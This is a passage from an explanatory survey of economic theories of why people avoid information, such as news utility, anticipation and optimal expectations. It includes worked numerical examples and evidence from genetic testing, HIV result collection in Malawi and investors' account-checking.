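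Eliaz and Spiegler consider letting utility depend on the prior as well as the posterior, and reject it. A Bayesian patient's prior today is the posterior she held yesterday, so the theory has to specify how far back her starting point lies. No experiment can offer her a choice between reaching the same posterior from two different priors, because nobody chooses a prior. The theory would also be too flexible, since a separate utility function for each prior can fit almost any behaviour. Making bad news count for more than equally good news would help restrict it, but that alone doesn't explain the patient's behaviour. From a prior of p, a conclusive test offers a gain of 1 − p with probability p and a loss of p with probability 1 − p. The expected gain and loss are equal before any weighting, so extra weight on losses makes her refuse the test at every prior.

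She could also drop expected utility and judge the 20 per cent branch of a test differently depending on what else might have happened. Eliaz and Spiegler doubt that anyone could justify a particular rule for doing this. Theorists usually defend alternatives to expected utility by weakening the independence axiom. But Bayes' rule is not linear in the prior and the signal, so an independence condition on lotteries over posteriors doesn't translate into an independence condition on signals. Eliaz and Spiegler conjecture that weaker conditions wouldn't translate either. Their objection is to the foundations of such a model and doesn't show that it would fail to fit people's choices. Schweizer and Szech already have a model of this kind, in which people prefer coarse tests because they overweight the last step to certainty.

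### News that draws attention to a belief

*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) replies directly to Eliaz and Spiegler. It builds on a 2018 theory by Golman and Loewenstein in which a belief affects a person's utility only to the extent that she pays attention to it. News draws attention to the belief it changes. Knowing that one is ill therefore hurts more than strongly suspecting it, and someone who expects bad news can pay less attention to the subject by not asking.

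Suppose, with invented numbers, that health feels like +10 and illness like −10, and that any test result doubles her attention and so doubles these feelings. If she has a 90 per cent chance of being healthy, her prospects feel like 9 − 1 = 8 now and will feel like 16 on average after a test, so she takes it. If the chance is 10 per cent, they feel like −8 and would feel like −16 on average, so she refuses. Someone who preferred to be ill would do the opposite, so we can now tell from her choices which belief she wants.

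The answer changes if attention depends on surprise. Golman and colleagues measure surprise by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far new probabilities depart from old ones. For a conclusive answer with prior probability p, it equals ln(1/p). If attention is 1 plus this amount, an optimistic patient's attention is 1.11 after good news and 3.30 after bad news. Her average feeling after the test is 0.9 × 11.05 − 0.1 × 33.03, or about 6.6, which is below the 8 she has without it. Leaving curiosity aside, she now refuses the test, and the pessimist accepts it because it would raise the average from −8 to −6.6. The theory therefore explains the patient's behavior only if unexpected answers don't attract too much extra attention. Since surprise depends on the prior, this approach is also a more disciplined version of the prior-dependent utility that Eliaz and Spiegler rejected.

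The theory is more convincing when it compares whole questions. Extra attention to a question is welcome if every possible answer is pleasant and unwelcome if every answer is unpleasant. Golman and colleagues ran five online experiments with 2,361 participants. In one, they varied how favourable the feedback on a test could be, and people wanted to see their results more when they expected good news. In others, participants were keener to learn the answer to a riddle if it seemed more important or if they had encountered the riddle more recently, even though the answer was of no use to them.

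A theory based only on probabilities and outcomes has difficulty explaining those results about riddles. Golman and colleagues give the example of two football matches that go into overtime with the same chances of each result, one live and one on tape delay. A fan may be much more curious about one than the other. But they go too far when they say that many earlier models imply that a person who avoids information when expecting bad outcomes must also avoid it when expecting good ones. When her only options are a conclusive test and no test, the patient with w(z) = z(1 − z)(1 − 2z) avoids the test when she expects a bad outcome but not when she expects a good one.

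### Choosing to be optimistic

Akerlof and Dickens let people choose beliefs as well as sources. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, developed this into a general theory. In their model, a person's beliefs are those that would make her happiest on average over her life, counting both the pleasure of looking forward and the results of acting on the beliefs. With two periods, the beliefs maximise

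W = ½Ê[u(c)] + ½E[u(c)],

where c is what she consumes in the second period, Ê uses her own probabilities and E uses the true ones. She always picks the act that is best according to her own beliefs, so too much optimism leads to costly mistakes.

A little optimism nearly always does more good than harm. Suppose that when a person overestimates her chances by x, she gains 10x in pleasure from anticipation and loses 50x² through worse decisions. If she overestimates by one percentage point, she gains 0.1 and loses 0.005. The best overestimate is ten points, where she gains 1 and loses 0.5. Brunnermeier and Parker call the gain first-order and the loss second-order, because a small error barely changes which decision is best. In their model of investment, people either put too much into an asset with a good expected return or bet against it, and they may buy lottery-like assets that lose money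 on average. Investors who start out identical can end up with different beliefs and bet against each other.

In this model, unlike Eliaz and Spiegler's, an agent's behaviour can reveal which beliefs the agent wants to hold. An agent who enjoys believing in the good state overestimates its probability, and one who hates believing in it underestimates that probability. An observer who knows the true odds can therefore tell the two agents apart.

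However, the theory doesn't explain well why anyone would refuse free information. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the choice of beliefs as hard-wired and unconscious, so the agent doesn't know she is biased. She updates her chosen prior by Bayes' rule and maximises ordinary expected utility by her own probabilities. Good's theorem therefore applies to her, and by her own reckoning free information can't hurt. Optimism can make a test seem so pointless that she won't take a short bus ride to get it, but she has no reason to pay to avoid the result.

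Her choices can also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option she doesn't take shouldn't change her choice between the others. Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, reports that Spiegler (2008) proved this in *On two points of view regarding revealed preference and behavioral economics*.

For example, suppose the good state has a true probability of 10 per cent, and the agent can take a sure 4 or a venture that pays 10 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. If she convinces herself that the good state is certain, she picks the venture, looks forward to 10 and gets 0.1 on average, a total of 10.1. The sure option gives her 4 in anticipation and 4 in fact, a total of 8, so she is better off deluded. Now add a reckless bet that pays 50 in the good state and loses 61 in the bad one. If she is certain of the good state,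 she now takes that bet, looks forward to 50 and loses 49.9 on average, a total of 0.1. She will still choose the venture only if she puts the probability of the good state at 60 per cent or less, which lowers the venture's total to at most 5.7. She now does better to hold accurate beliefs and take the sure 4, so the reckless bet changes her choice even though she never takes it.

### Giving up Bayes' rule

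Eliaz and Spiegler themselves would rather drop the assumption of Bayesian updating. They give the example of a person who treats every source as perfectly reliable. If the student who is 60 per cent sure that her thesis is good does this, she has a 64 per cent chance of becoming certain that it is good with the kind adviser, 60 per cent with the honest one and 54 per cent with the harsh one. She can now prefer the kind adviser whatever her prior, because her average posterior no longer has to equal her prior. But she has to choose the adviser for being kind and then disregard that kindness when she hears the praise.

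Salonia's agent foresees that she will bend ambiguous news towards the beliefs she likes and be tempted to act on the result. In Salonia's example, an investor is deciding whether to open her banking app. The app will show either that the market is bad or that it is good or normal, without showing which. She can't explain away the first result, but she will read the second as good and invest too much. She may leave the app closed if she expects a bad market and open it if she expects a good one. Her behaviour is close to that of the patient whom Eliaz and Spiegler couldn't explain.

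Salonia proves that choices between packages of information and later options can identify a person's prior, her tastes over beliefs and the strength of her temptation. The crucial observation is whether she would look at the information if she could first commit to a sensible plan, for instance by handing her investments to an adviser. An investor who fears her overconfidence would then look, but the heir with the unread will would still refuse.

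## Disappointment and news measured against expectations, from 2009

An employee who expected a bonus of $20,000 and gets $10,000 may be less happy than a colleague who expected $10,000 and got it. Most models of anticipation leave this out, because they treat hope and dread as feelings that end when the outcome arrives. Kőszegi lets expectations change how the outcome feels. He also assumes that an expectation, once formed, can't be undone, so the employee can't lower hers when she learns the size of her bonus.

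### Plans that a person can believe

If expectations affect how outcomes feel, what a person will choose depends on what she expected. But a rational person expects whatever she is going to choose. Kőszegi's solution concept, personal equilibrium, requires the two to match. Suppose she forms an expectation f in the first period, and in the second she picks from a set of lotteries and gets utility u₂(f, z) from the outcome z. Then f is a personal equilibrium if

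1. f is one of the lotteries she will be able to pick, and
2. once she has expected f, no other available lottery g suits her better: E_f[u₂(f, z)] ≥ E_g[u₂(f, z)].

If she also has a choice in the first period, she makes it knowing which expectations will follow.

Kőszegi's example is a diner whose utility depends on the meal she expects and the meal she eats. Her earlier and later selves have exactly the same utility function:

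| | Eats a light meal | Eats a rich meal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a light meal | 2 | 3 |
| Expected a rich meal | 0 | 1 |

Her best plan is to expect the light meal and eat it, which gives her 2. But once she has spent the day expecting it, the rich meal would give her 3, so she would order that. She can foresee this, so she can't expect the light meal. The only personal equilibrium is to expect the rich meal and eat it, which gives her 1. She would pay up to 1 for a restaurant without rich food. As in Caplin and Leahy's model, the conflict arises because her later self can no longer affect what she felt earlier.

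Options a person never takes can also matter. Kőszegi describes an athlete recovering from knee surgery who can train hard, train half-heartedly or not train at all. If she expected to train hard and did, she would get a utility of 16, but with that expectation she would get 17 from training half-heartedly. If she expects to train half-heartedly, she becomes discouraged and prefers not training, which gives her 9, to training half-heartedly, which gives her 8. The only plan she can believe she will follow is not to train, which gives her 4.

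Now suppose she can hire a motivating trainer but can't train half-heartedly. If she expected not to train, she would hire the trainer (5 against 4), and if she expected to hire the trainer, she would rather train hard by herself (13 against 12). Training hard by herself is now the only plan she can believe. She never hires the trainer, but she needs to know that she could, because that rules out a plan not to train.

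Sometimes more than one plan is self-fulfilling. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their recent expectations. For example, suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at 100 and the price is 90. On top of these ordinary values, she adds each gain once and subtracts each loss twice. If she expected to buy the shoes, buying them gives her 100 − 90 = 10. Going home without them gives her 90 − 200 = −110, because she counts the money she kept as a gain and the missing shoes as a loss. If she didn't expect to buy them, buying gives her 10 + 100 − 180 = −70 and going home gives her 0. In both cases, she strictly prefers to do what she expected to do.

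Buying gives her more utility, and Kőszegi and Rabin often assume that people in her position can simply expect to buy. They call the result a preferred personal equilibrium. Kőszegi is less sure that this is always possible. A pessimist may be too listless to study and so confirm her low expectations, and she can't necessarily become an optimist just because optimism would also be self-confirming.

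### When partial news is worse than none

Kőszegi identifies how people feel about disappointment as another reason to avoid information. Suppose a job seeker will get a great, a mediocre or a terrible job with equal probability, and can't affect which. To separate disappointment from dread, Kőszegi assumes that the job seeker's utility is linear in her expectations, so she doesn't mind uncertainty itself.

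He measures disappointment aversion for any two outcomes as the utility she loses by getting the worse one when she expected the better, minus the utility she gains by getting the better one when she expected the worse. In his example, it is 24 for the great and terrible jobs, 2 for the great and mediocre jobs, and 1 for the mediocre and terrible jobs.

If she hears nothing in advance, her expectations are spread over all three jobs. Because her utility is linear, this is like expecting a job drawn at random and getting one from a separate random draw. The chance of expecting the great job and getting the terrible one is 1/9, and so is the chance of the reverse. Each pair of jobs therefore lowers her expected utility by a ninth of its disappointment aversion, compared with knowing the outcome.

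- If she learns everything in advance, she gains (24 + 2 + 1)/9 = 3 compared with ignorance.
- If she learns only whether she has the mediocre job, there is a two-thirds chance that she doesn't. She then faces even chances of the great and terrible jobs, which costs her 24 × ½ × ½ = 6 compared with knowing. On average she is ⅔ × 6 = 4 worse off than with full knowledge, and so 1 worse off than with none.

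She wants full information but would refuse news about the mediocre job alone, because ruling that job out exposes her to the disappointment she minds most. Kőszegi proves that she would welcome partial news too if her disappointment aversion came from adding up differences between the outcomes in one or more respects. The figure for the great and terrible jobs could then be at most 2 + 1 = 3. The example doesn't need a condition this strict, since news about the mediocre job would help her as long as that figure was below 6.

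The Kreps–Porteus formula can't represent her preferences. When only the great and terrible jobs are possible, she likes all information, so h would have to be convex from her worst payoff to her best. She would then also like to hear whether she had the mediocre job.

### Two separate departures from the standard theory

The diner, the shopper and the job seeker behave in ways that no ordinary expected-utility maximiser would. Kőszegi proves that any difference in behaviour must involve at least one of the three phenomena they illustrate. His theorem applies to an agent who meets four conditions:

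- She is time-consistent. Whenever her later self would rather depart from what she expected, her earlier self would have preferred to expect that departure and carry it out.
- She is information-neutral, which means that she doesn't care whether she learns early or late about things she can't affect.
- She has no self-fulfilling expectations of the shopper's kind. If two plans are both personal equilibria, her later self is indifferent between them, whichever one she expected.
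- She is never satiated. Whatever she expected, there is no upper limit to the utility that outcomes could give her later self.

Such an agent chooses exactly as if she were maximising expected utility over physical outcomes alone. She may have strong feelings about the future, but an observer could not detect them from her choices.

The satiation condition is also needed for Kőszegi's other theorem, that a time-consistent agent whose past expectations don't change the value of later outcomes behaves as Kreps and Porteus describe. Both theorems become false if any of their conditions is removed.

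Aversion to information and dynamic inconsistency are therefore separate departures from the standard theory. The heir with the unread will shows only the first, and the diner shows only the second. Her utility is 2 for expecting a light meal plus 1 for eating a rich one, so if a coin toss decided her dinner, she would get 1.5 on average whether she heard the result in the morning or at the table.

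### Good and bad news

In the two-period model, a person can't be disappointed when she learns something, because she has no earlier expectation to compare it with. *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009) added disappointment to the model. There, a person gets news utility each time her beliefs about present or future consumption change, and bad news lowers her utility more than equally large good news raises it.

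Suppose she has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100 in tomorrow's draw, and a fall in her prospects counts twice as much as an equal rise.

- If she hears nothing until the draw, her prospects then rise or fall by 50. Her expected news utility is ½ × 50 − ½ × 2 × 50 = −25.
- Suppose instead that she gets a hint today that is right 80 per cent of the time. Her prospects rise to 80 or fall to 20, which is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 2 × 30 = −15. After a good hint, tomorrow's draw is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 2 × 80 = −16. After a bad hint it is worth 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 2 × 20 = −16. The total is −31.

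The hint makes her 6 worse off because it can mislead her. If it gives her false hope, she gains 30 today and loses 80 tomorrow. If it gives her a false alarm, today's loss counts double but tomorrow's relief does not.

These figures assume that news hurts as much today as it would tomorrow. Kőszegi and Rabin think it more plausible that news matters less when the outcome is further away, though they note there was hardly any evidence on this. If today's news has half the weight, the hint is worth −7.5 − 16 = −23.5, which is better than waiting. In general, if early news has a weight of γ, she wants a hint that is right with probability q only if γ < 2q − 1, so however little early news matters to her, she won't want a hint that is too weak.

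Kőszegi's patients, by contrast, almost always want news if it is minor enough, since few of them start at a kink in their utility. News utility has a kink between gains and losses that moves with the person's beliefs, so she is always at it. A long series of small news items can then be extremely unpleasant. If her chance of the prize moved up or down by 5 percentage points at a time until she knew the result, it would take 100 steps on average. Each step would lower her expected utility by 2.5, for a total of 250, ten times the loss from hearing the result at once.

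Kőszegi and Rabin don't believe this extreme prediction, since many investors check their shares daily and many sports fans follow the score. They suggest that expectations take time to adjust, so a small change soon after another doesn't count as a new gain or loss. Their model also implies that someone who has just had bad news may want more news. If her prospects have already fallen by 30 today, news that could raise or lower them by 5 only makes the loss a little smaller or larger. On average, hearing it makes her feel no worse now, and it leaves her less to be disappointed about later.

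Some indirect evidence suggests that people dislike getting news in pieces. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters (1997) found that students bet less on a lottery when they saw the result of every round than when they saw only the combined result of three rounds. Charles Bellemare and colleagues (2005) found that more frequent feedback reduced betting even when everyone had to fix their bets for three rounds. But people who mistakenly judged each round in isolation would also bet less, so the experiments don't establish that subjects were managing their feelings.

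News utility can also make people inconsistent. Suppose a saver plans to spend the same amount this year and next. Once she expects this, the pleasant surprise of spending an extra dollar now raises her utility by 1, while the bad news about next year lowers it by 2γ. If γ is less than one half, she spends the dollar. She can foresee this, so like the diner she ends up expecting to overspend and gets no pleasant surprise when she does. *Essays on Expectations-Based Reference-Dependent Consumption and Portfolio Choice* (Pagel, 2014) applied the same preferences to lifetime saving and investment choice.

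### A similar result without feelings

In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010) derived a dislike of piecemeal news from how people choose between ordinary lotteries. His agent values a multi-stage lottery by working backwards, replacing each remaining lottery with the sure sum she would accept in its place. She doesn't care whether uncertainty ends early or late, provided it ends all at once.

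Dillenberger proves that such an agent always prefers a single draw to a series of draws with the same overall odds if and only if she satisfies a condition he calls negative certainty independence. This condition requires that if she prefers a gamble to a sure sum, she still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. Losing its certainty can therefore make the sure sum less attractive relative to the gamble, but not more.

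The woman in Wakker's argument, who chose between chances of 3,000 and 4,000, shows how the proof works. Suppose she first learns whether she gets to play, with a one-in-four chance, and, if she does, whether she has won 4,000, with a four-in-five chance. She values a four-in-five chance of 4,000 less than a sure 3,000, so she values the two-stage gamble less than a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. She values that less than a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 in a single draw, which has the same overall chance of winning.

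Many people choose as she does. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people, of whom 80 per cent preferred the sure 3,000 and 65 per cent preferred the 20 per cent chance of 4,000. Dillenberger's condition excludes only the opposite reversal, which is uncommon. In one replication, 16 of the 119 people who violated expected utility made that reversal. When the outcomes are losses, people's choices tend to violate the condition, so by Dillenberger's theorem they should sometimes prefer to learn about losses in stages.

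Splitting a gamble into stages can greatly reduce its value. Suppose someone gets a prize if most of a series of fair coin tosses land heads, and at each toss she gives the better result a weight of 45 per cent instead of 50. If she watches 101 tosses one at a time, she values the gamble as much as a 16 per cent chance of the prize. With 1,001 tosses, she values it as much as a chance of less than 0.1 per cent. Dillenberger suggests that this could help explain why people overpay to insure cheap objects such as phones, because without insurance they would face the risk again every week.

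Neither this theory nor the basic version of news utility can explain why a patient would refuse a conclusive genetic test. Dillenberger proves that his agents value perfect information at least as highly as any other source of information, whatever decision they face. Kőszegi and Rabin find that when information will come out eventually, learning it all at once is never worse than learning it any other way. Both theories can explain why an investor doesn't look at daily prices, but explaining the patient's refusal seems to require dread or some other reason to prefer years of not knowing.

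### Small victories and false hope

To isolate the effect of losses weighing more than gains, Kőszegi and Rabin assumed that a gain of 20 feels exactly twice as good as a gain of 10. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed that it feels less than twice as good, and that a loss of 20 feels less than twice as bad as a loss of 10. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019) adds this diminishing sensitivity to news utility, which gives people a reason to get good news in pieces and bad news all at once.

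They illustrate it with two people. Bob has a relative in quarantine, who is healthy if she gets through every day without falling ill. Ann is waiting for a job offer that could come on any day, and if none has come by the end of the last day, she has been rejected. Suppose there are two days, each with an 80 per cent chance that nothing happens. If nothing happens on either day, Bob's chance of a good outcome rises from 64 per cent to 80 and then 100, while Ann's falls from 36 per cent to 20 and then 0. Suppose also that a rise of x percentage points adds √x to utility and a fall of x points subtracts 2√x.

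| | Hears everything at the end | Follows events daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | −1.92 | 0.00 |
| Ann | −4.80 | −9.09 |

Bob would pay to phone every day, and Ann would pay for a filter that holds back the firm's emails until the end. Without diminishing sensitivity, both would prefer to hear everything at the end, by exactly the same margin. Diminishing sensitivity therefore lets an observer tell from their choices which outcome each of them hopes for. This is impossible in Eliaz and Spiegler's framework, but their result does not apply to news utility, because news utility depends on the belief a person starts from as well as the one she reaches.

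In the published version of *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*, Duraj and He (2024) predict that people prefer hearing everything at once to getting bad news gradually and good news suddenly. They also predict that people prefer gradual good news and sudden bad news to hearing everything at once, but only if diminishing sensitivity is strong enough relative to the extra weight on losses. The second prediction fits the experiment by Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, whose subjects preferred this kind of news.

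But a kind adviser may be unable to deliver news in this way. If good news comes in pieces, some people who receive the early pieces must later hear the worst, because otherwise the first piece would reveal the outcome. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient is ill, the patient thinks she has an even chance of being healthy, and losses weigh no more than equal gains. If the doctor tells her now, she loses √50, or 7.07. If the doctor first raises her estimate to 80 per cent, she gains √30 and later loses √80, a net loss of 3.47. The doctor would therefore encourage every patient, so patients would learn to ignore encouragement. Duraj and He prove that no useful communication is possible in this case.

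The doctor can become credible again if the patient gives extra weight to losses. If losses count three times as much as gains, hearing the truth leaves the patient worse off by 21.2, and having her hopes raised to 80 per cent leaves her worse off by 21.4, so the doctor no longer gains by offering that much false hope. In Duraj and He's example with even odds and square roots, encouragement can be credible only if losses count at least about 2.4 times as much as gains. A patient who minds bad news more may be better off, because she can believe her doctor.

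## Evidence from patients and investors, 1996 to 2026

In the mid-1990s Caryn Lerman, an American cancer genetics specialist, and her colleagues offered 279 adults from families with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer the results of a test showing whether they had inherited the mutation in the BRCA1 gene linked to their family's cancers. Only 43 per cent asked for the result. Among the 192 who completed a first interview, 60 per cent asked for it.

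Patients in Kőszegi's model refuse the result because they fear bad news, but Lerman's figures also suggest more ordinary reasons. The odds of asking for the result were nearly four times as high for people with health insurance as for those without it. Someone without insurance may be unable to pay for the screening or surgery that makes the result useful, and may worry that a bad result will make insurance harder to buy. People who knew more about the test were also keener to have the result, so some of those who knew less may have misjudged what it could tell them.

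Economists often cite a second study by Lerman's team, from 1998, but they give different figures for it. Caplin and Leahy report that 169 of 396 people (43 per cent) declined the test, while Eliaz and Spiegler put the share at 46 per cent. The study's abstract gives a sample of 327 and no refusal rate. The study examined distress after people were offered a test. Among those who already had a lot of cancer-related stress, the depression rate rose from 26 to 47 per cent within a month in people who declined the test. It fell in those who learned they didn't have a mutation and didn't change in those who learned they did.

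If these people declined in order to spare themselves distress, they seem to have failed. But they were not randomly assigned to decline, and the review *Psychological outcomes and risk perception after genetic testing and counselling* raises the possibility that they would have had a poor outcome whether or not they knew their results. People may also overestimate how much bad news will hurt. In Kőszegi's model, such a patient would still refuse the test because she acts on the feelings she expects to have, even though she is wrong about them.

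The cancer studies also don't show how strong the reluctance is. Many people make little use of the results, so even a mild dislike of bad news could outweigh the small benefit of testing. CancerNetwork reports another analysis by Lerman, of 282 people from 40 high-risk families, in which few took preventive measures or followed screening advice, whether or not they had taken the test.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

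People who know whether they will develop Huntington's disease plan their lives differently, although the disease has no cure. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a parent or other close relative with the disease and had not taken the genetic test when they joined the study. Researchers interviewed and examined them about every nine months between 1999 and 2010. About 7 per cent took the test in that time, and only about 5 per cent took it before showing any signs of the disease. The test cost $200 to $300 in laboratory fees, or perhaps twice that with the consultations most centres require.

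The study excluded anyone who had already taken the test, so it left out the people most eager to know. Oster and colleagues reply that only 5 to 10 per cent of people at risk ever take a predictive test, so the study can't have excluded many people.

At each visit an examiner looked for signs such as involuntary movements and judged how likely the participant was to have the disease, but didn't share that judgement with them. Participants estimated their own chance of carrying the mutation. As the signs raised the actual risk towards 100 per cent, the average estimate rose only from about 40 per cent to just over 50. When the examiner was at least 99 per cent confident that untested participants had the disease, those participants' own estimates averaged 52 per cent, and 11 per cent of them said they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

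The study also covered eight kinds of life event. Five were more common among people who were certain they carried the mutation than among people who were certain they didn't. Those who were certain they carried it were about 5 percentage points more likely to retire in any given year and 16 points more likely to report a major financial change. They were also more likely to divorce, to change how they spent their free time and, surprisingly, to have a pregnancy, though the pregnancy result comes from a very small sample. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) found that people with a shorter life expectancy complete less education and job training.

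Untested people planned as if they were healthy. Across the five kinds of event combined, even those whose signs put their risk above 90 per cent were only 1.9 points more likely to make a change than people who knew they were free of the mutation, while people who knew they had it were 10.2 points more likely. The 1.9-point estimate has a standard error of 2.4, which rules out a difference nine tenths as large as that for known carriers, but not a difference half as large.

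### Is the optimism chosen?

Oster and colleagues explain these results with a version of optimal expectations, Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that people hold the beliefs that make them happiest on balance. Suppose someone who plans correctly gets a utility of 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill. Suppose also that planning for the wrong state lowers her utility by 0.9, and that looking forward to an outcome is worth 0.8 times as much as the outcome itself.

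- At a 50 per cent risk, she can skip the test, convince herself that she is healthy and get 0.8 from looking forward. She later gets 1 or −0.9, an average of 0.05, for a total of 0.85. If she takes the test, she gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 on average, so the test is worth 0.05.
- At a 90 per cent risk, skipping the test gives her 0.8 − 0.71 = 0.09 and taking it gives her 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.18. The test is now worth 0.09.

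If she didn't care about anticipation, the test would be worth 0.45 to her at a 50 per cent risk. When she does care about it, a small inconvenience of 0.07 is enough to put her off at that risk, but not at a 90 per cent risk. This fits the finding that people with the clearest signs were the most likely to take the test.

Unlike the agent in Brunnermeier and Parker's original theory, the person in Oster and colleagues' model has a reason to avoid information. She decides about the test before she settles on a belief, so she can refuse it and remain free to believe that she is healthy. This is hard to see as a conscious decision, since she would have to know the true odds when she refuses and then forget them. Oster and colleagues say that nobody has to choose a belief deliberately, and that people might just ignore signs they don't like.

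Oster and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting a standard model with a high cost of testing. Only 20 per cent of participants said the financial cost was an important reason for not taking the test, and only 8 per cent cited the time it took, but 60 per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Canadians, who needn't fear losing health insurance, took the test only slightly more often than Americans (7 per cent against 5). A standard model also has to assume that planning for illness when healthy is at least nine times as bad as planning for health when ill, or it can't explain why people with a 90 per cent risk plan as if they were healthy. But when Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire or have children too early or too late, the answers were split fairly evenly.

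Many people also take the test after they know they are ill. In a second set of data, 75 per cent of those who noticed symptoms while still untested went on to take it. The test costs as much as it did before and they learn less from it, but they no longer have any hope to lose. Oster and colleagues assume that proof of the disease has some value, for instance in a disability claim. Procrastination could explain why a small cost puts people off the test, but in its simple form it can't explain why they are too optimistic. Kőszegi's model can't explain the optimism either, because his patients hold accurate beliefs.

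The case against Kőszegi therefore depends on how biased the beliefs were. People with few signs gave an average estimate of 40 per cent, which may not be optimistic. Oster and colleagues calculate that someone who reaches her early forties without symptoms has a risk of only 37 per cent, and the average participant was 42. People with clear signs certainly underestimated their risk, but the title of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, which discusses this study, suggests that the disease itself may be partly responsible. Oster and colleagues answer that mental confusion would be unlikely to lower the estimates consistently. Failing to notice one's own symptoms would, however. They correct for this using people who already know they have the mutation, but those people may watch themselves more closely. Unawareness still can't explain the 11 per cent who said they had no chance of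 carrying the mutation, because someone who has noticed nothing should give a figure closer to 50.

### Paying people to hear their HIV results

An experiment in rural Malawi suggests that many people's reluctance to learn their HIV status is weak. In 2004, nurses went door to door offering a free HIV test, which 91 per cent of 3,185 people accepted (Thornton 2008, *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*). Two to four months later, people could get their results at tents about two kilometres from their homes. Each person drew a token from a bag for a voucher worth between nothing and three dollars, which they could cash only after hearing a result. A dollar was about a day's wage.

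Among people who drew a zero instead of a voucher, 34 per cent collected their results. The share was 43 percentage points higher among people with a voucher of any value, and even the smallest vouchers, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, roughly doubled it. Thornton concludes that psychological barriers, "if they exist at all", are easy to overcome with small cash rewards.

The payment measures only the balance of a person's reasons for and against going, so someone who goes for a small payment may still feel strong dread. For example, a person who values the result at $2.95 and would give up three dollars to avoid both the dread and the walk will go for ten cents. But for about a third of the sample to be this close to indifference, strong reasons on each side would have to cancel out almost exactly in one person after another. More likely, most of these people didn't feel strongly either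 way.

The vouchers may also have worked by reducing stigma. Neighbours might assume that someone visiting the tent had reason to worry, and a voucher gave people another reason to be there. In Balaka, a mostly Muslim district where women may be less free to travel, women without a voucher were less likely to go than men without one, but women and men with vouchers were equally likely to. Drawing a zero may also have discouraged people who would otherwise have gone. An interviewer overheard one woman say she hadn't gone because there was nothing there for her.

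Oster and colleagues instead emphasise that about a fifth of people did not collect their results even though they would have been paid to do so. Some may have been afraid. People with HIV were 5.5 percentage points less likely to collect their results, as we would expect if those who suspected they were infected avoided finding out. But people with HIV were also more likely to be too ill to walk, and people who thought they were likely to be infected were no less likely to collect their results than anyone else.

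Travel and delay clearly matter. *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi*, a summary of the project by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that rapid testing at home raised take-up the most. Thornton notes that almost everyone who takes a rapid test stays for the result, whereas only about 65 per cent of people tested at clinics across Africa came back for theirs. Fear could explain part of this difference, since people who don't want to know their status can refuse a rapid test from the start.

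The difference in how likely bad news was helps reconcile the results from Malawi with those on Huntington's disease. Suppose that mood falls with the square of the probability of illness, as it did for the walker and her forecast. The average harm from a conclusive test is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the risk. At a 50 per cent risk this is 0.25. In Thornton's sample 6.3 per cent had HIV, which gives 0.06, so the same feelings would produce about a quarter of the aversion. The true difference was probably smaller, because people in the sample tended to overestimate their risk.

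Learning the result had only a modest effect on what people did. Two months later, interviewers offered everyone cheap condoms. Sexually active people who had learned that they had HIV bought two more on average than those who had HIV but hadn't collected their results. Learning that they were negative made no detectable difference. Thornton (2012), in *HIV Testing, Subjective Beliefs and Economic Behavior*, found that after two years, learning the result no longer affected people's beliefs about whether they were infected. Oster and colleagues assume that nobody can unlearn a conclusive result, which is more plausible for Huntington's disease than for HIV, because someone who tests negative for HIV can still catch it later.

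### Investors who don't look

An investor can check an online account privately and in seconds, so cost, insurance and stigma hardly matter as reasons not to look. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews two studies in which investors looked at their portfolios less when the stock market was down (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009; Sicherman and colleagues, 2016). Karlsson and colleagues called this the ostrich effect.

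The ostrich effect, in which investors check their accounts less after the market falls, could have causes other than painful beliefs. Knowing her balance may be more useful to an investor after a rise, for example if she is thinking of selling at a profit. She may also avoid looking after a fall because she doesn't trust herself not to sell in a panic. Golman and colleagues mention this as a possible benefit of not looking, and in that case the ostrich effect would be a form of self-control.

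Sicherman and colleagues' weekend data help separate these explanations. Investors were more likely to log in several times over a single weekend when the market had risen. The market was closed, so they couldn't trade and learned nothing new from a second look. They seem simply to have enjoyed looking. Eliaz and Spiegler's framework can't explain this, because the second look leaves every probability unchanged, but the behavior fits Golman and Loewenstein's theory of attention.

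The weekend pattern, however, is better evidence that investors enjoy looking at gains than that they find it painful to look at losses. If they look more after rises than after falls, gains may be attracting them, losses may be keeping them away, or both. Only staying away because of losses would count as avoiding useful information. Even then, an investor who doesn't log in has usually heard that the market is down, so all she avoids learning is how badly her own shares have done.

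### How common avoidance is

Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, combined 92 studies and six sets of survey data, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They estimate that 30 per cent of people avoid medical information or are likely to.

| Condition | Share avoiding information | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
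| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

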